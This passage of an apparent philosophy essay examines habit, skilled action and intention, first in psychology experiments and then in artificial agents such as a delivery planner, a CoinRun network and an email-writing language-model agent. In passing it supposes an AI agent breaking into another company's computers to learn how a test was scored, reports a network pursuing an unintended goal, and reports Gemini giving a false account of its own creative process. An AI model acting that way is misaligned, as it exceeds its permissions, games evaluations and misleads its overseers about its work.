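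These experiments are much better evidence for Dreyfus than the story about Knoblauch, but they support less than he claimed. A golfer who attends to one point in her swing, as the experimenters instructed, is thinking about a part of the action. McDowell's explanation, that this interferes because it turns the part into a separate action, fits the results at least as well as Dreyfus's. An expert also has little to decide when she makes a short putt on a flat indoor surface. She might benefit from thinking on a real course, where the slope and the grass vary. None of the golfers had to think "I am putting", so the experiments did not test whether *that* thought would do any harm.

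Beilock and Thomas Carr had earlier asked golfers to describe putting. Experts gave fuller accounts than novices of how one putts in general, but remembered less about the putt they had just made. They remembered more when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter. Explanation on request therefore has at least two forms, an account of how one generally does something and an account of how one did it this time, and skill affects them differently. The woman who cannot recall stopping at a red light ten minutes ago has the same gap, and she would probably have remembered the drive better in an unfamiliar van.

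### How to test for a habit

In everyday speech, a habit is any settled way of acting, and for Ricoeur it is a power that serves the will. Many experimental psychologists use the word more narrowly for a response that no longer depends on the current value of its outcome. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard test with rats. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, explain, it has three steps:

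1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill after eating some.
3. The rats return to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so they cannot learn anything new about it.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less often once they no longer want the food it delivers. To do this, they must have learned that pressing brings food, and must connect this with how much they now want the food. After very long training, they keep pressing even when they no longer want it. Psychologists conclude that the lever or the cage now triggers the movement directly, and they call this a habit.

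For rats, the test is roughly what Anscombe's question is for speakers. If a typist says she is opening a drawer to get an envelope, we expect her to leave it shut once she learns it contains none. A moderately trained rat passes a similar test, although it can't answer questions. It uses what it has learned to get something it wants, which comes close to Giddens's definition of an intentional act. This is some of the best evidence that purposive action requires neither language nor a thought about oneself, though someone who reserves "intentional" for acts done for reasons can call the rat's behavior merely purposive.

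It also explains why a habit in the narrow sense looks unintentional. If the rat is full and presses anyway, it does not seem to be pressing for anything. A person in the same position might say "I don't know why I did that, I didn't even want it." She might also say "No reason", as Anscombe's doodler does, and then the pressing could still be intentional. The test cannot distinguish these replies, but if she really did not want the food, it rules out that she pressed to get it.

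### The search for overtrained people

Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported in 2009 that long practice could give people habits that persist after they stop wanting the reward. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks; 16 practiced on one day and 15 over three days. The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer enjoyed it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing.

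De Wit's team tried five times between 2011 and 2016 to show that longer training makes people less sensitive to such a change, and failed each time.

| Experiment | People | Training compared | How an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
| Pressing pedals to avoid noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
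| Pressing keys to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Participants ate their fill |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses by 74 per cent on the side where no shock could come, and by 2 per cent on the other side. In New York, the three-day group pressed on average 8,642 times in training and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet both then pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. The statistics give moderate evidence against an effect of training in the coin and New York experiments, but almost none either way in the experiments on shocks and noise. Still, Tricomi's result suggested an effect large enough that de Wit and colleagues should have found it easily.

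Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to replicate Tricomi's finding, but they drew a different conclusion. Most of their participants did not adjust at all, whether they had trained for one day or three. Both teams inferred that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these participants still wanted the food, since they could take it home and did not have to eat it.

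Vázquez-Millán's team replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth money, then told participants that gold would reduce their earnings. Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly changed what they did and 36 changed less. The amount of training made no difference to how far people held back from gold in particular, and a larger share of the group with more training clearly adjusted (40 of 52, compared with 31 of 55). The participants who adjusted least also tended to find the gold less unpleasant after the announcement, and some had probably misunderstood it. Vázquez-Millán's team found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Pool's and Gera's data.

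The correlation between disliking the gold and avoiding it was only 0.32, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain every case. But explaining each apparent habit by some other goal, such as relieving boredom or pleasing someone, can make the claim that a goal lies behind the behaviour irrefutable, as Jan De Houwer warns in a passage cited by Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021). Vázquez-Millán's team did better by measuring how people felt about the outcome and showing that this was related to what they did. At present there is little good evidence that a few days of practice at pressing keys makes people act out of habit as overtrained rats do.

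### Habits under time pressure

People may form habits but be good at overriding them. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, tested this by controlling how long people had to prepare a response. One group practised pressing four keys in response to four symbols, for 4,000 trials over four days. Another group practised for about 40 trials. Both groups then learned that two of the symbols had swapped keys. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* reports that when people had to respond quickly, the group with more practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

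It appears that practice had made the old response available very early, and that people replaced it with the correct one if they had time. This bears on Ricoeur's claim that an attentive will is stronger than any association. The participants knew the new rule, were trying to follow it and were presumably attending closely, but they still pressed the old key when they were short of time.

Swapping two keys differs from making an outcome worthless, and Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* They gave everyone six days of similar training, with 1,440 trials each, and then allowed between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The 28 people who had to switch to a different response made fewer habitual errors when they had more time to prepare, as Hardwick's team had found, but the 29 people who had to hold back when the outcome was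 worthless made more.

Rafei's team had expected time pressure to increase habitual errors in both tasks. Perhaps people with almost no time often failed to respond at all, which counts as correct when the task is to do nothing. Whatever the reason, the result makes it harder to say that both experiments measure the same kind of habit. Hardwick's experiment is good evidence that practised responses are ready before people have worked out what to do, but not that people keep doing things that no longer serve a purpose.

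### Why a routine may not be a habit

A woman who has driven to work by the same road for six years has a habit in the ordinary sense. But if her office closes, she will probably stop making the drive. The drive depends on the value of its outcome, so it fails the psychologists' test for a habit, even if she thinks little about it on the way.

A response can feel automatic without being a habit in the narrow sense. In the experiments reported in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people describe their responses as more automatic but did not make those responses less sensitive to outcomes. The paper suggests that a measurable change in sensitivity might take weeks or months of practice, so some of the driver's responses may still be habits in this sense. Her turn at the usual junction is a good candidate, since on Saturday she made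 it even though it took her away from her sister's house.

A routine might be goal-directed as a whole and still have habits among its parts. *Hierarchical Action Control* argues for this arrangement, in which goal-directed and habitual control collaborate as well as compete. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, designed a task that can measure both at once. Their 60 participants carried out goal-directed actions that either agreed with a practised sequence or went against it. A typist's goal and her practised sequence nearly always agree, because the keys she has practised for "begin" are the ones she needs, so experiments that look for habits by making them conflict with goals leave out most of what habits do.

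### Guiding a movement without intervening

Harry Frankfurt, in *The Problem of Action* (1978), offered a way to count such routines as actions. He thought that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it goes on, not because of the events that caused it. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who is content with its speed and direction. Even while the driver does nothing, he is guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

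Skilled typing largely satisfies this condition. Logan found in the early 1980s that typists usually stop within a letter or two of hearing a stop signal, often in the middle of a word. A typist absorbed in what she is writing is therefore in much the same position as the coasting driver, although she is striking several keys a second.

Bill Pollard applied a similar idea to habit in *Explaining Actions with Habits* (2006). On his account, people perform habitual actions repeatedly and automatically but can still intervene in them. This ability distinguishes habits from reflexes and makes people responsible for what they do out of habit. He also thought that we can explain a habitual action by citing the habit, without supposing that a particular belief and desire caused it on that occasion. The man who stands at the usual distance from his neighbour on the stairs seems to be an example.

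The experiments mostly support Pollard's view that people can intervene in their habitual behaviour. Given time, people who have practised a response thousands of times can replace it with another, and they usually stop responding for a reward that has become worthless. But Hardwick's participants could not reliably intervene within the first half-second or so. People can therefore intervene more reliably in a stretch of behaviour than in each movement within it. A typist, for example, can stop in the middle of a word but can't always stop a keystroke already under way.

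Being able to intervene is also not enough to make an action intentional, since a typist can stop drumming on the desk at any moment even if she is not doing it intentionally. Her reasons for intervening matter too. She would stop typing if she saw that she had the wrong date, because the date matters to what she is trying to say, but nothing in the drumming would count as a comparable mistake.

### Intentions at several levels

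The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie proposed in *The Phenomenology of Action* (2008) that an action can involve three kinds of intention. A distal intention sets a goal in advance and helps the person plan for it, as when a typist decides at breakfast to answer her landlord. A proximal intention starts the action in a particular situation and keeps it on course, so that she types this sentence at this desk now. Motor intentions specify the details of the movements, such as how far a finger must travel. Each level has its own monitoring, on its own timescale, and the person is normally least aware of the motor level.

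The distinction between proximal and motor intentions fits the hidden-hand experiment. The participant was aware of her proximal intention to draw a straight line, but hardly noticed her motor intentions changing as the computer tilted the line. The typing experiments also fit, because the outer loop checks words on the screen and the inner loop checks keystrokes. Searle's concept of intention in action covers both proximal and motor intentions, so it does not explain why the typist can report one and not the other.

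It is less clear that motor intentions are really intentions. They may be the same sort of process that corrects a person's balance while she stands in a queue, and we would not ordinarily say that she intends each shift of weight. Pacherie can answer that a motor intention gets its goal from the intention above it, whereas the balance corrections do not get theirs from an intention to queue. But then the movement is part of an intentional action because of this connection. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia have pointed out that the connection is hard to explain. An intention to type "begin" has a content that can be stated in a sentence, but a motor representation probably has a different form, more like a map of a movement. Something has to ensure that the two fit together, and practice presumably helps.

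Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain proposed an account of expertise called meshed control in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). On this account, an expert usually thinks about larger matters, such as strategy and the current situation, and leaves execution mostly to automatic processes. When conditions get harder, she thinks more about the details too. For example, a typist gives no thought to the spelling of "begin", but slows down and attends to each letter of an unfamiliar Polish surname. They therefore disagree with Dreyfus's view that thought disappears from action as skill improves.

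The golf experiments fit this account well. An easy putt does not need attention to the swing, so telling golfers to attend to it interferes with their putting. A strange putter makes the task harder, and golfers who use one remember more of what they did, presumably because they attended to it. The account is also consistent with Montero's whispering dancers. But if "harder" means whatever makes people think more, the account predicts nothing. Difficulty has to be defined independently of what the expert reports, for example by an unfamiliar tool or a shorter time to respond.

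### What goes wrong in a slip

Action slips are a useful test because they are skilled movements that do not serve the person's goal. They are also common. In the late 1970s, the psychologist James Reason asked 35 people to keep a diary of their slips for two weeks, and they recorded more than 400. The true number was probably higher, since people cannot record slips they do not notice.

Wood and colleagues reanalysed data on action slips and found that habitual responses are activated whatever a person's goals are, but can also serve those goals. They reject the assumption that behaviour must be either completely goal-directed or completely indifferent to goals. On their account, the junction prompts the woman to turn on both Tuesday and Saturday, though the turn takes her where she is going only on Tuesday. Since the habit is the same on both days, the finding supports Ricoeur's distinction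 between the two turns by whether they serve the journey.

Frankfurt and Pollard, like Giddens, can explain why the Saturday turn is something she does, but they have more difficulty explaining what was wrong with it. She was ready to intervene if a cyclist pulled out or the car drifted, so she was guiding the car along the road. But she was not at that moment ready to correct the route, because she had not noticed it was wrong. So it is better to ask what a person would have corrected than whether she could have intervened at all.

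Pacherie's levels help to locate the mistake, since different slips arise at different levels. *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* separates planning errors, in which the typist intends the wrong thing, from motor errors, in which she intends the right thing but her fingers do something else. Leaving out a word is usually a planning error. The paper cites earlier results in which people reported planning errors as often when they only imagined typing as when they typed, but reported fewer motor errors when they imagined it. We should expect this pattern if planning errors arise before the movement.

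Typing "being" for "begin" is probably a motor error, since the letters are right but in the wrong order. Typing "think" for "thing" could be either a motor error or a wrong choice of word. If the typist chose the wrong word, her fingers typed it correctly, and on Logan and Crump's account she should not slow down until she sees the screen. If she chose the right word but her fingers followed a more familiar sequence of keys, she might slow down at once. Her typing speed might therefore show which of these happened, though her own report would be a poor guide.

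The Saturday turn is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a passenger asks "Where are you going?" just as the driver starts to turn. If she says "To my sister's", she still had her plan, and the junction triggered a practised turn that did not fit it. If she says "To work", she has lost track of the plan and is turning on purpose towards a place she did not mean to go to that day. Her hands would move the same way in both cases, so a record of her steering could not distinguish them. Her answer helps to do so, although it is not infallible, because the question may remind her of her sister.

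Meshed control explains why the slip happened when it did. She was thinking about something else, and the junction was so familiar that nothing drew her attention to it. If there had been roadworks at the turn, she would probably have remembered where she was going. Unlike Ricoeur's appeal to inattention, this explanation makes a prediction that an experimenter could test in a driving simulator. But it can't explain every slip, because Hardwick's participants made theirs while concentrating. People who know what they want to do and are attending to it can still need another few tenths of a second before their hands do it.

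## Does an artificial agent need tacit competence to have intentions?

A driver who turns towards her office out of habit on a Saturday, when she means to go somewhere else, is using a skill that does not serve her purpose. In people such lapses are usually short. Engineers can build machines with almost any combination of skill, goals and self-description, which makes it easier to see what an intention depends on.

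The planner is a robot that delivers post in an office building. It stores a list of goals, such as "parcel 14 is in room 203", and a description of itself that includes its position, its load and the charge in its battery. Its programmers listed what each action requires and changes. To open a door, for instance, the robot must be next to it, and afterwards the door is open. The planner searches for a series of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal, and carries it out. At any moment it can print its goal, its plan and the step it has reached. Researchers in California built a similar robot, called Shakey, in the late 1960s.

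The game-player is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers. It plays CoinRun, a video game in which a figure runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The network receives the screen image and outputs a button press. During training, an algorithm adjusted the numbers so that presses leading to the coin became more likely. The network has no list of goals, and nobody gave it a description of itself.

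The letter agent answers its owner's email. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents of this kind consist of a language model and a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls for and returns the results to it in a loop. Suppose the agent's owner types "Find a day for the roofers and tell the landlord." The agent checks her calendar, finds that Monday is free and emails the landlord that the work can begin then. The prompt contains both the agent's goal and the statement that it is an assistant with access to her mail, while its ability to write a polite email is encoded in the model's weights.

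### Competence nobody wrote down

Programmers wrote the planner's competence as explicit rules, but nobody wrote down the game-player's competence, and an engineer can print every number in its network without finding a rule about when to jump. A violinist cannot put her feel for the bow into words either, but she is at least aware of the pressure she cannot describe, while there is no particular reason to think the network is aware of anything.

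Whether such competence is know-how depends partly on how it came about. In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer start from Ryle's contrast between the dispositions of objects, such as a vase's fragility, and the abilities of agents, which are acquired through practice and lost through disuse. They class the capacities of rule-based programs with the dispositions of objects. A rule-based chess program that keeps losing to the same strategy will go on losing to it, because losing doesn't change the program. Systems that learn from reward, however, acquire their abilities through trial and feedback. Kasirzadeh and McGeer compare the simpler of these abilities to habits and the more advanced ones to skills, but find enough differences from human abilities to call them a third, "blended" kind.

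Their contrast is less sharp once training ends. Engineers usually fix a network's weights before they put it to use. After that, a game-playing network doesn't learn from falling into a pit, however often it happens, just as the chess program doesn't learn from losing. Ryle thought that in intelligent practice each performance modifies the next, and by that standard a network with fixed weights is no longer intelligent, however it learned. The letter agent does a little better. If its calendar search returns an error, the error message becomes part of its next prompt, and it may try another way. But it starts afresh the next day unless the harness has saved notes.

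It still seems reasonable to credit the game-player with know-how in a modest sense, because it can handle levels it has never met and so has not simply memorised which buttons to press. The planner has some unwritten competence too, since its processor carries out its rules without looking up further rules for applying them. Ryle's regress shows that no machine could work otherwise. If this counts as tacit competence, every agent trivially needs some. But carrying out an instruction is more like a reflex than a skill, so the important question is whether an agent needs *learned* competence to have intentions.

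### Prediction as the only test

Dennett would say no. He distinguished three "stances" that people can take to predict what a thing will do. They can predict an alarm clock's behaviour from its physical make-up or, more easily, from what its makers designed it to do. With a chess program, it is often quickest to assume that it wants to win, believes that the rook is undefended, and will act rationally on that belief and desire. This is the intentional stance. For Dennett, anything that people can reliably predict in this way has intentions, "whatever its innards". All three machines can qualify, including the one that has learned nothing and the one that has no description of itself.

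The test admits fewer systems than it seems to. Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that nobody predicts a pocket calculator any better by supposing that it is trying to get its sums right. The supposition doesn't help because the calculator does not seek out any state or restore that state after a disturbance.

Suppose an artificial agent broke into another company's computers during a security test, and an investigator concludes that it was trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This motive is more than a label for what happened, because it implies that an agent that already understood the scoring would have had less reason to break in.

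A common objection is that people ascribe purposes far too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall that viewers of psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's simple cartoon saw triangles and circles chasing and fighting one another. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a crude scripted chatbot, thought that it understood them. Dennett can reply that these ascriptions predict badly, since ELIZA stops seeming to understand after a few odd questions.

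Dennett has more difficulty explaining which intention a system has when several ascriptions predict its behavior equally well. In the original version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "it is after the coin" and "it is heading for the right-hand end" predict the same button presses. Dennett would say that the two ascriptions make different predictions about levels in which the coin is somewhere else. That is correct, but an observer would have to change the game to test those predictions.

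### What happens if the outcome comes free

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this idea into a definition. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth. The definition covers only the intention *with which* an agent acts, not plans for the future.

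Ward and colleagues use a causal model, which lists the agent's options, the chance events that matter, how each affects the others, and how much the agent gains in each case. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent might observe. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes an outcome *o* in circumstances *e* if there are a set of outcomes Y that includes *o*, a set of circumstances W that includes *e*, and some other available policy π′, such that:

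1. EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed in W). Here EU is expected utility, the average gain weighted by probability. "Fixed" means that in circumstances W, the outcomes in Y turn out as they would have done under π.
2. No smaller choice of Y or W would make this true.

In other words, the agent would do at least as well by switching to π′ if Y were guaranteed either way. The second clause excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

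One example is an algorithm that recommends videos and receives a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. The user is in the mood for either comedy or drama, and watches any video that suits his mood or is addictive. Sometimes he falls asleep with the video running, which also produces a reward of 1. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for comedy, 0.4 for drama and 0.2 for sleep. The algorithm always shows addictive videos, and the alternative policy is to always show comedies.

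| Policy | Comedy mood (0.4) | Drama mood (0.4) | Asleep (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Always comedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Always comedy, but he watches in a drama mood anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Showing only comedies is worse than the algorithm's policy by 0.4. The gap closes if the user is certain to watch when he is in a drama mood, and no smaller guarantee closes it. So the algorithm intentionally causes him to watch when he is in that mood. Comparing the algorithm's policy with showing only dramas shows that it also intentionally causes him to watch when he is in a comedy mood. It never intentionally causes him to "watch" in his sleep, because he does that whatever it shows.

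The result depends on which alternative policy is used for comparison. If the alternative is to show whatever suits the viewer's mood, it also earns 1.0 with nothing fixed, so getting him to watch is no reason to prefer addictive videos to suitable ones. If the addictive videos also make him late for work, the algorithm does not intend that either, because his lateness doesn't affect what it earns. Similarly, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, he destroys the car unintentionally by this definition. Giddens's definition gave the same result for Anscombe's man at the pump.

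An agent's expected utility is hard to work out from the numbers inside a network, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which observers fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. Other researchers had already done something similar with the game CoinRun. When they put the coin right in front of an agent trained on the original levels, it ran on to the right-hand end, so it had not been pursuing the coin. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did change course for it. Both kinds of agent run and jump competently, so that competence does not determine what they are trying to reach.

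Ward and colleagues tried the same test on the language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it told him to take the aspirin. This suggests that the first answer was meant to get him to seek help. When GPT-4 was instructed to make a user say "banana", it kept hinting after he said "apple" but stopped after he said "banana".

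In their last example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused to when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies, implausibly, that GPT-4 translated the text *so that* he would know how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named one, or that naming it changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

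This difficulty is general, because a researcher can move a coin without saying anything, but to fix an outcome for a chatbot she has to add a sentence, which may change much else. Agents with tools should be somewhat easier to test. She could enter a date for the roofers in the calendar, leave the instructions alone, and see whether the letter agent still looks for a free day, although the model would still receive the entry as text. Ward and colleagues also concede that their definition suits systems that adapt nearly optimally to changes in their surroundings, and that it is unclear how far language models do.

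### Learning from outcomes

None of this requires the agent to have learned anything. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) thinks that the right sort of learning makes a machine an agent. In supervised learning, an algorithm compares each output with a correct answer. A network that labels photographs learns this way, and its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, each output changes the situation the system faces, and training favours outputs for what they lead to later. A chess program can thus learn to give up a knight for a better position. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and holds that systems trained by reinforcement are agents while those trained by supervision are not.

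This draws a sensible line between the photograph labeller and the game-player. But suppose an engineer uses supervised training to make a second network copy the game-player's button presses, and it happens to end up with exactly the same weights. The two would always play identically, but on this view only the first would be an agent. Someone who thinks that a thing's function depends on its history, as a heart's does, can accept this, but it is harder to accept for anyone who wants agency to explain what a system does. The letter agent has a mixed history, because its model first learned to predict the next word of existing text, and developers often train such models further by reinforcement.

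Dung compares agents on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. He adopts the learning requirement only for planning. Hard-wired sensitivity to instrumental value doesn't count, because he thinks planning adds to agency only if it involves some flexibility. Oddly, the planner then gets no credit for planning, even though it finds another route at once if someone locks a corridor and updates its map. The original game-player, by contrast, ran past the coin as soon as somebody moved it. Searching through possible actions can therefore provide flexibility, as learning can.

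The planner is more goal-directed than the game-player under Dung's scheme, which uses psychologists' distinction between habits and actions that depend on the current value of an outcome. If the office manager deletes parcel 14 from the list, the planner abandons the trip. Nobody can tell the game-player that coins have become worthless, so with its numbers fixed it will go on collecting them, as overtrained rats go on pressing their lever. A game-player that has learned to look for coins therefore passes the test that Ward and colleagues propose but fails the one that Adams and Dickinson devised for rats. The letter agent can probably pass both, since its owner only has to write that the roofers have cancelled.

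According to Dung, Butlin has argued elsewhere that some learning systems act for reasons. These systems learn how their surroundings change and choose actions by working out what each would lead to. Dung objects that unconscious processes in the brain may do the same. Such a process might well have moved the hand of someone drawing a straight line on a tilted screen, and we would not say that the process acted for a reason. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether such reflection is necessary, which seems wise, because a baby who pulls a cloth to get a toy would fail the requirement.

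### Bodies and upbringing

For Dreyfus, both planning and training leave out the body. He argued for decades that human know-how is not a set of rules and that programmers would never capture it in one. The planner has the weakness he predicted, since it cannot deal with a wet floor unless somebody has described wet floors to it. The game-player has no such rules, and in one respect it fits his account of absorbed coping better than any human does, because it presses a button in response to a picture without any thought of a goal or of itself.

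Dreyfus accepted that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, but argued that a network would generalise from experience as people do only if it had a body and needs like theirs. The first game-playing network partly supports him. A person who had collected a hundred coins at the right-hand end of a level would still go for the coin if it were moved, which the network did not do. But the researchers got a network to go for the moved coin by varying the levels it trained on, without giving it a body.

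The letter agent is a more serious problem for Dreyfus. By 2026, as van Duijn and colleagues describe, agents of this type were searching the web, writing and running programs, and conducting correspondence. An agent can therefore be competent at a wide range of tasks without a body, though it may need one for physical tasks such as opening a stiff drawer. Dreyfus could still claim that nothing *matters* to such an agent, because it cannot feel the tension of being badly placed. That may be true, but no performance could refute it, and he had meant the claim to explain what computers would be unable to do.

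Searle excluded machines for a different reason. He held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon, like digestion. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby reject this view, along with Davidson's requirement that an agent have a whole network of logically connected beliefs. Against Davidson, they argue that babies and animals take part in joint activities without such a network, and that his view would require children to jump from having no intentions to having them in full. This is persuasive, although the letter agent may be closer to meeting Davidson's requirement than they assume. It can say that coffee is a liquid and that people pour liquids, so it at least produces sentences that would express such beliefs.

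The argument from babies does not work against Searle, because babies are alive. Strasser and Wilby reply to him only that being alive may be one of several ways to meet the conditions for agency. This reply shifts the burden of proof to Searle but does not show that he is wrong. They themselves call their conclusion that some machines can act together with people a default assumption.

The letter agent's tone is some evidence against Collins's view that a society's tacit knowledge would be the hardest kind for machines to acquire. The agent thanks the landlord, doesn't mention its owner's chest and leaves the landlord room to refuse, though it has never met anyone. Collins's own work suggests how this might be possible. He spent years talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, without doing any of their research. When he and a physicist both answered a set of technical questions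 in writing, most of the specialists who judged the answers could not tell which were his. If people can become fluent in a practice through talk alone, it is less surprising that a model can acquire some of that fluency through text. Collins would insist that the years of conversation matter. He might add that customs change, and that a model with fixed parameters can take account of the changes only if somebody supplies the information.

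Another version of the social argument applies however well the machine performs. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that only the people who use a language model undertake commitments, and only they decide whether its output is correct. If the letter agent promises Monday and Monday is a public holiday, the landlord will complain to the agent's owner. Fenoglio attributes this to the model's position rather than its ability, so no behaviour could show that a model undertakes commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions might give machines such a position.

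He seems right about promises but not about intentions. A cat stalking a bird intends to catch it without undertaking any commitment, and a baby can pull a cloth on purpose though nobody holds it to account. An agent can act on purpose without a place among people who give and ask for reasons, though it needs one to be a competent member of society in Giddens's sense.

### Borrowed goals

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that any goals a machine pursues belong to the people who designed, approved and deployed it. Her main example is a program that monitors a patient's mental health and suggests when to seek help. The program may learn warning signs that nobody listed, and it may set itself smaller goals. But the goal of helping the patient belongs to its designers, as does the policy of erring on the side of caution. Popa therefore grants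 machines a minimal agency and reserves acting on one's *own* goals for more advanced agents, such as human adults. Freire and colleagues similarly use "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence towards objectives that people have given it.

Popa's main concern is responsibility, and her argument about it is strong. If the program wrongly tells a patient that he is well, it makes sense to ask who tested it. Her argument is weaker as an account of intention, because an agent can intend what somebody else wanted first. When a secretary writes to the landlord because her employer told her to, she does so on purpose. Popa could answer that the secretary has made the goal her own, for instance because she wants to keep her job, and that a machine has nothing comparable.

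The game-player that ran past the coin is harder for Popa to explain. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, and nobody wanted it to go to the right-hand end for its own sake. Popa treats cases in which machines go wrong, such as a robot toy that runs around and injures a child, as failures to serve human goals or values, which call for better design. Engineers should treat them that way, but if the game-player is pursuing anything, it is pursuing something no human had in mind, so its goal can hardly be borrowed.

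Strasser and Wilby instead distinguish choosing means to a given end from evaluating the end itself, and think that current machines can do only the former. They think neither Dennett's intentional stance nor his design stance fits such machines, so they recommend an "AI-stance", in which a person treats the machine she is working with as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends. This is useful advice for someone using the planner, but the game-player does not choose means by comparing them. The letter agent may reply that it would be kinder to give the landlord two dates. That looks like a remark about ends, but such remarks may or may not reflect what guides the agent's behaviour.

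### Ricoeur and Giddens on the three machines

On paper, the planner meets Ricoeur's definition of a decision better than most people do. Its list contains a future action, it assigns that action to itself rather than to the other robot on the second floor, and it has checked its battery. But suppose a programmer mistakenly swaps the two robots' names throughout its files. The planner will now describe itself as the other robot but still send commands to its own wheels. Its wiring makes the delivery its own, much as a person's reach for a coffee cup is her own without her having to represent herself. So the planner's explicit description of itself does not supply the self-relation Ricoeur had in mind, and it isn't clear that the wiring does either.

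The planner also lacks a body that serves as the organ of its acts, in Ricoeur's sense. If it has to work out every turn of its wheels, it acts on its body, like someone lifting a numb hand with the other one. The game-player has something like habits, but Ricoeur regarded habits as powers that serve a will, and the game-player has no project for them to serve. At most, a game-player that has learned to look for coins has a "pragma", a thing to be done that completes its run.

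The letter agent begins with a command, and for Ricoeur, whoever receives a command must make the decision. The agent may then write a plan to check the calendar and choose a day. Its list of tools roughly corresponds to a person's sense of what they can do, and either can be wrong. The plan resembles a project if it determines which tools the agent uses. If the agent would have used the same tools without the plan, it is only more text.

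Early in *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens remarked that the "knowledgeability" found in nature in the form of "coded programmes" is distant from the cognitive skills of human agents. He was comparing societies with things in nature that reproduce themselves, and presumably had something like genetic codes in mind. The remark is not about computers, so it does not show that he ruled out artificial agents. His definitions are a better guide to his position on them.

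According to Giddens, an agent acts intentionally only if it uses what it knows or believes about the outcome. The planner stores the information that opening the door will let it through, and uses that information to get through. If stored information can count as belief, the planner acts intentionally. Yet it has almost no practical consciousness, because it can print nearly everything it relies on. The game-player tracks the screen from moment to moment and can keep playing in new levels without being able to say how. This is about as close as a machine comes to having practical consciousness without discursive consciousness. But the game-player may have only a tendency to jump at certain sights, with no information about what jumping leads to. If so, it does nothing intentionally, even though it monitors what it is doing.

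The letter agent has some of both. It chooses a day based on what it finds in the calendar, and it checks the result of each step. It also relies on a sense of how people write to landlords that nobody put into rules. This learned competence does not seem necessary for having an intention, since the planner has intentions with hardly any of it. But if Ricoeur was right to separate deciding from wishing, it does affect which intentions an agent can have. A planner with ready-made letters could intend to tell the landlord "Monday", but not to do so tactfully.

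## What artificial agents can say about their own actions

Before emailing the landlord, the letter agent may tell its owner, "I intend to offer him Monday." A person who said this would normally be expressing an intention and showing that she knows she has it. A language model has learned from a lot of text in which people say what they intend, so it could produce the sentence even if it had nothing resembling an intention. Freire and colleagues call people's tendency to perceive a mind behind humanlike text "linguistic pareidolia", since it resembles seeing faces in clouds.

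Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. Gemini wrote six lines and listed six steps, including brainstorming and picturing the animals on the savanna. It also claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They concede that "thinking about the key characteristics of elephants" might loosely correspond to some activity in the network, but they think it far more likely that Gemini was imitating what human writers say about their work.

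### Accuracy, causation and access

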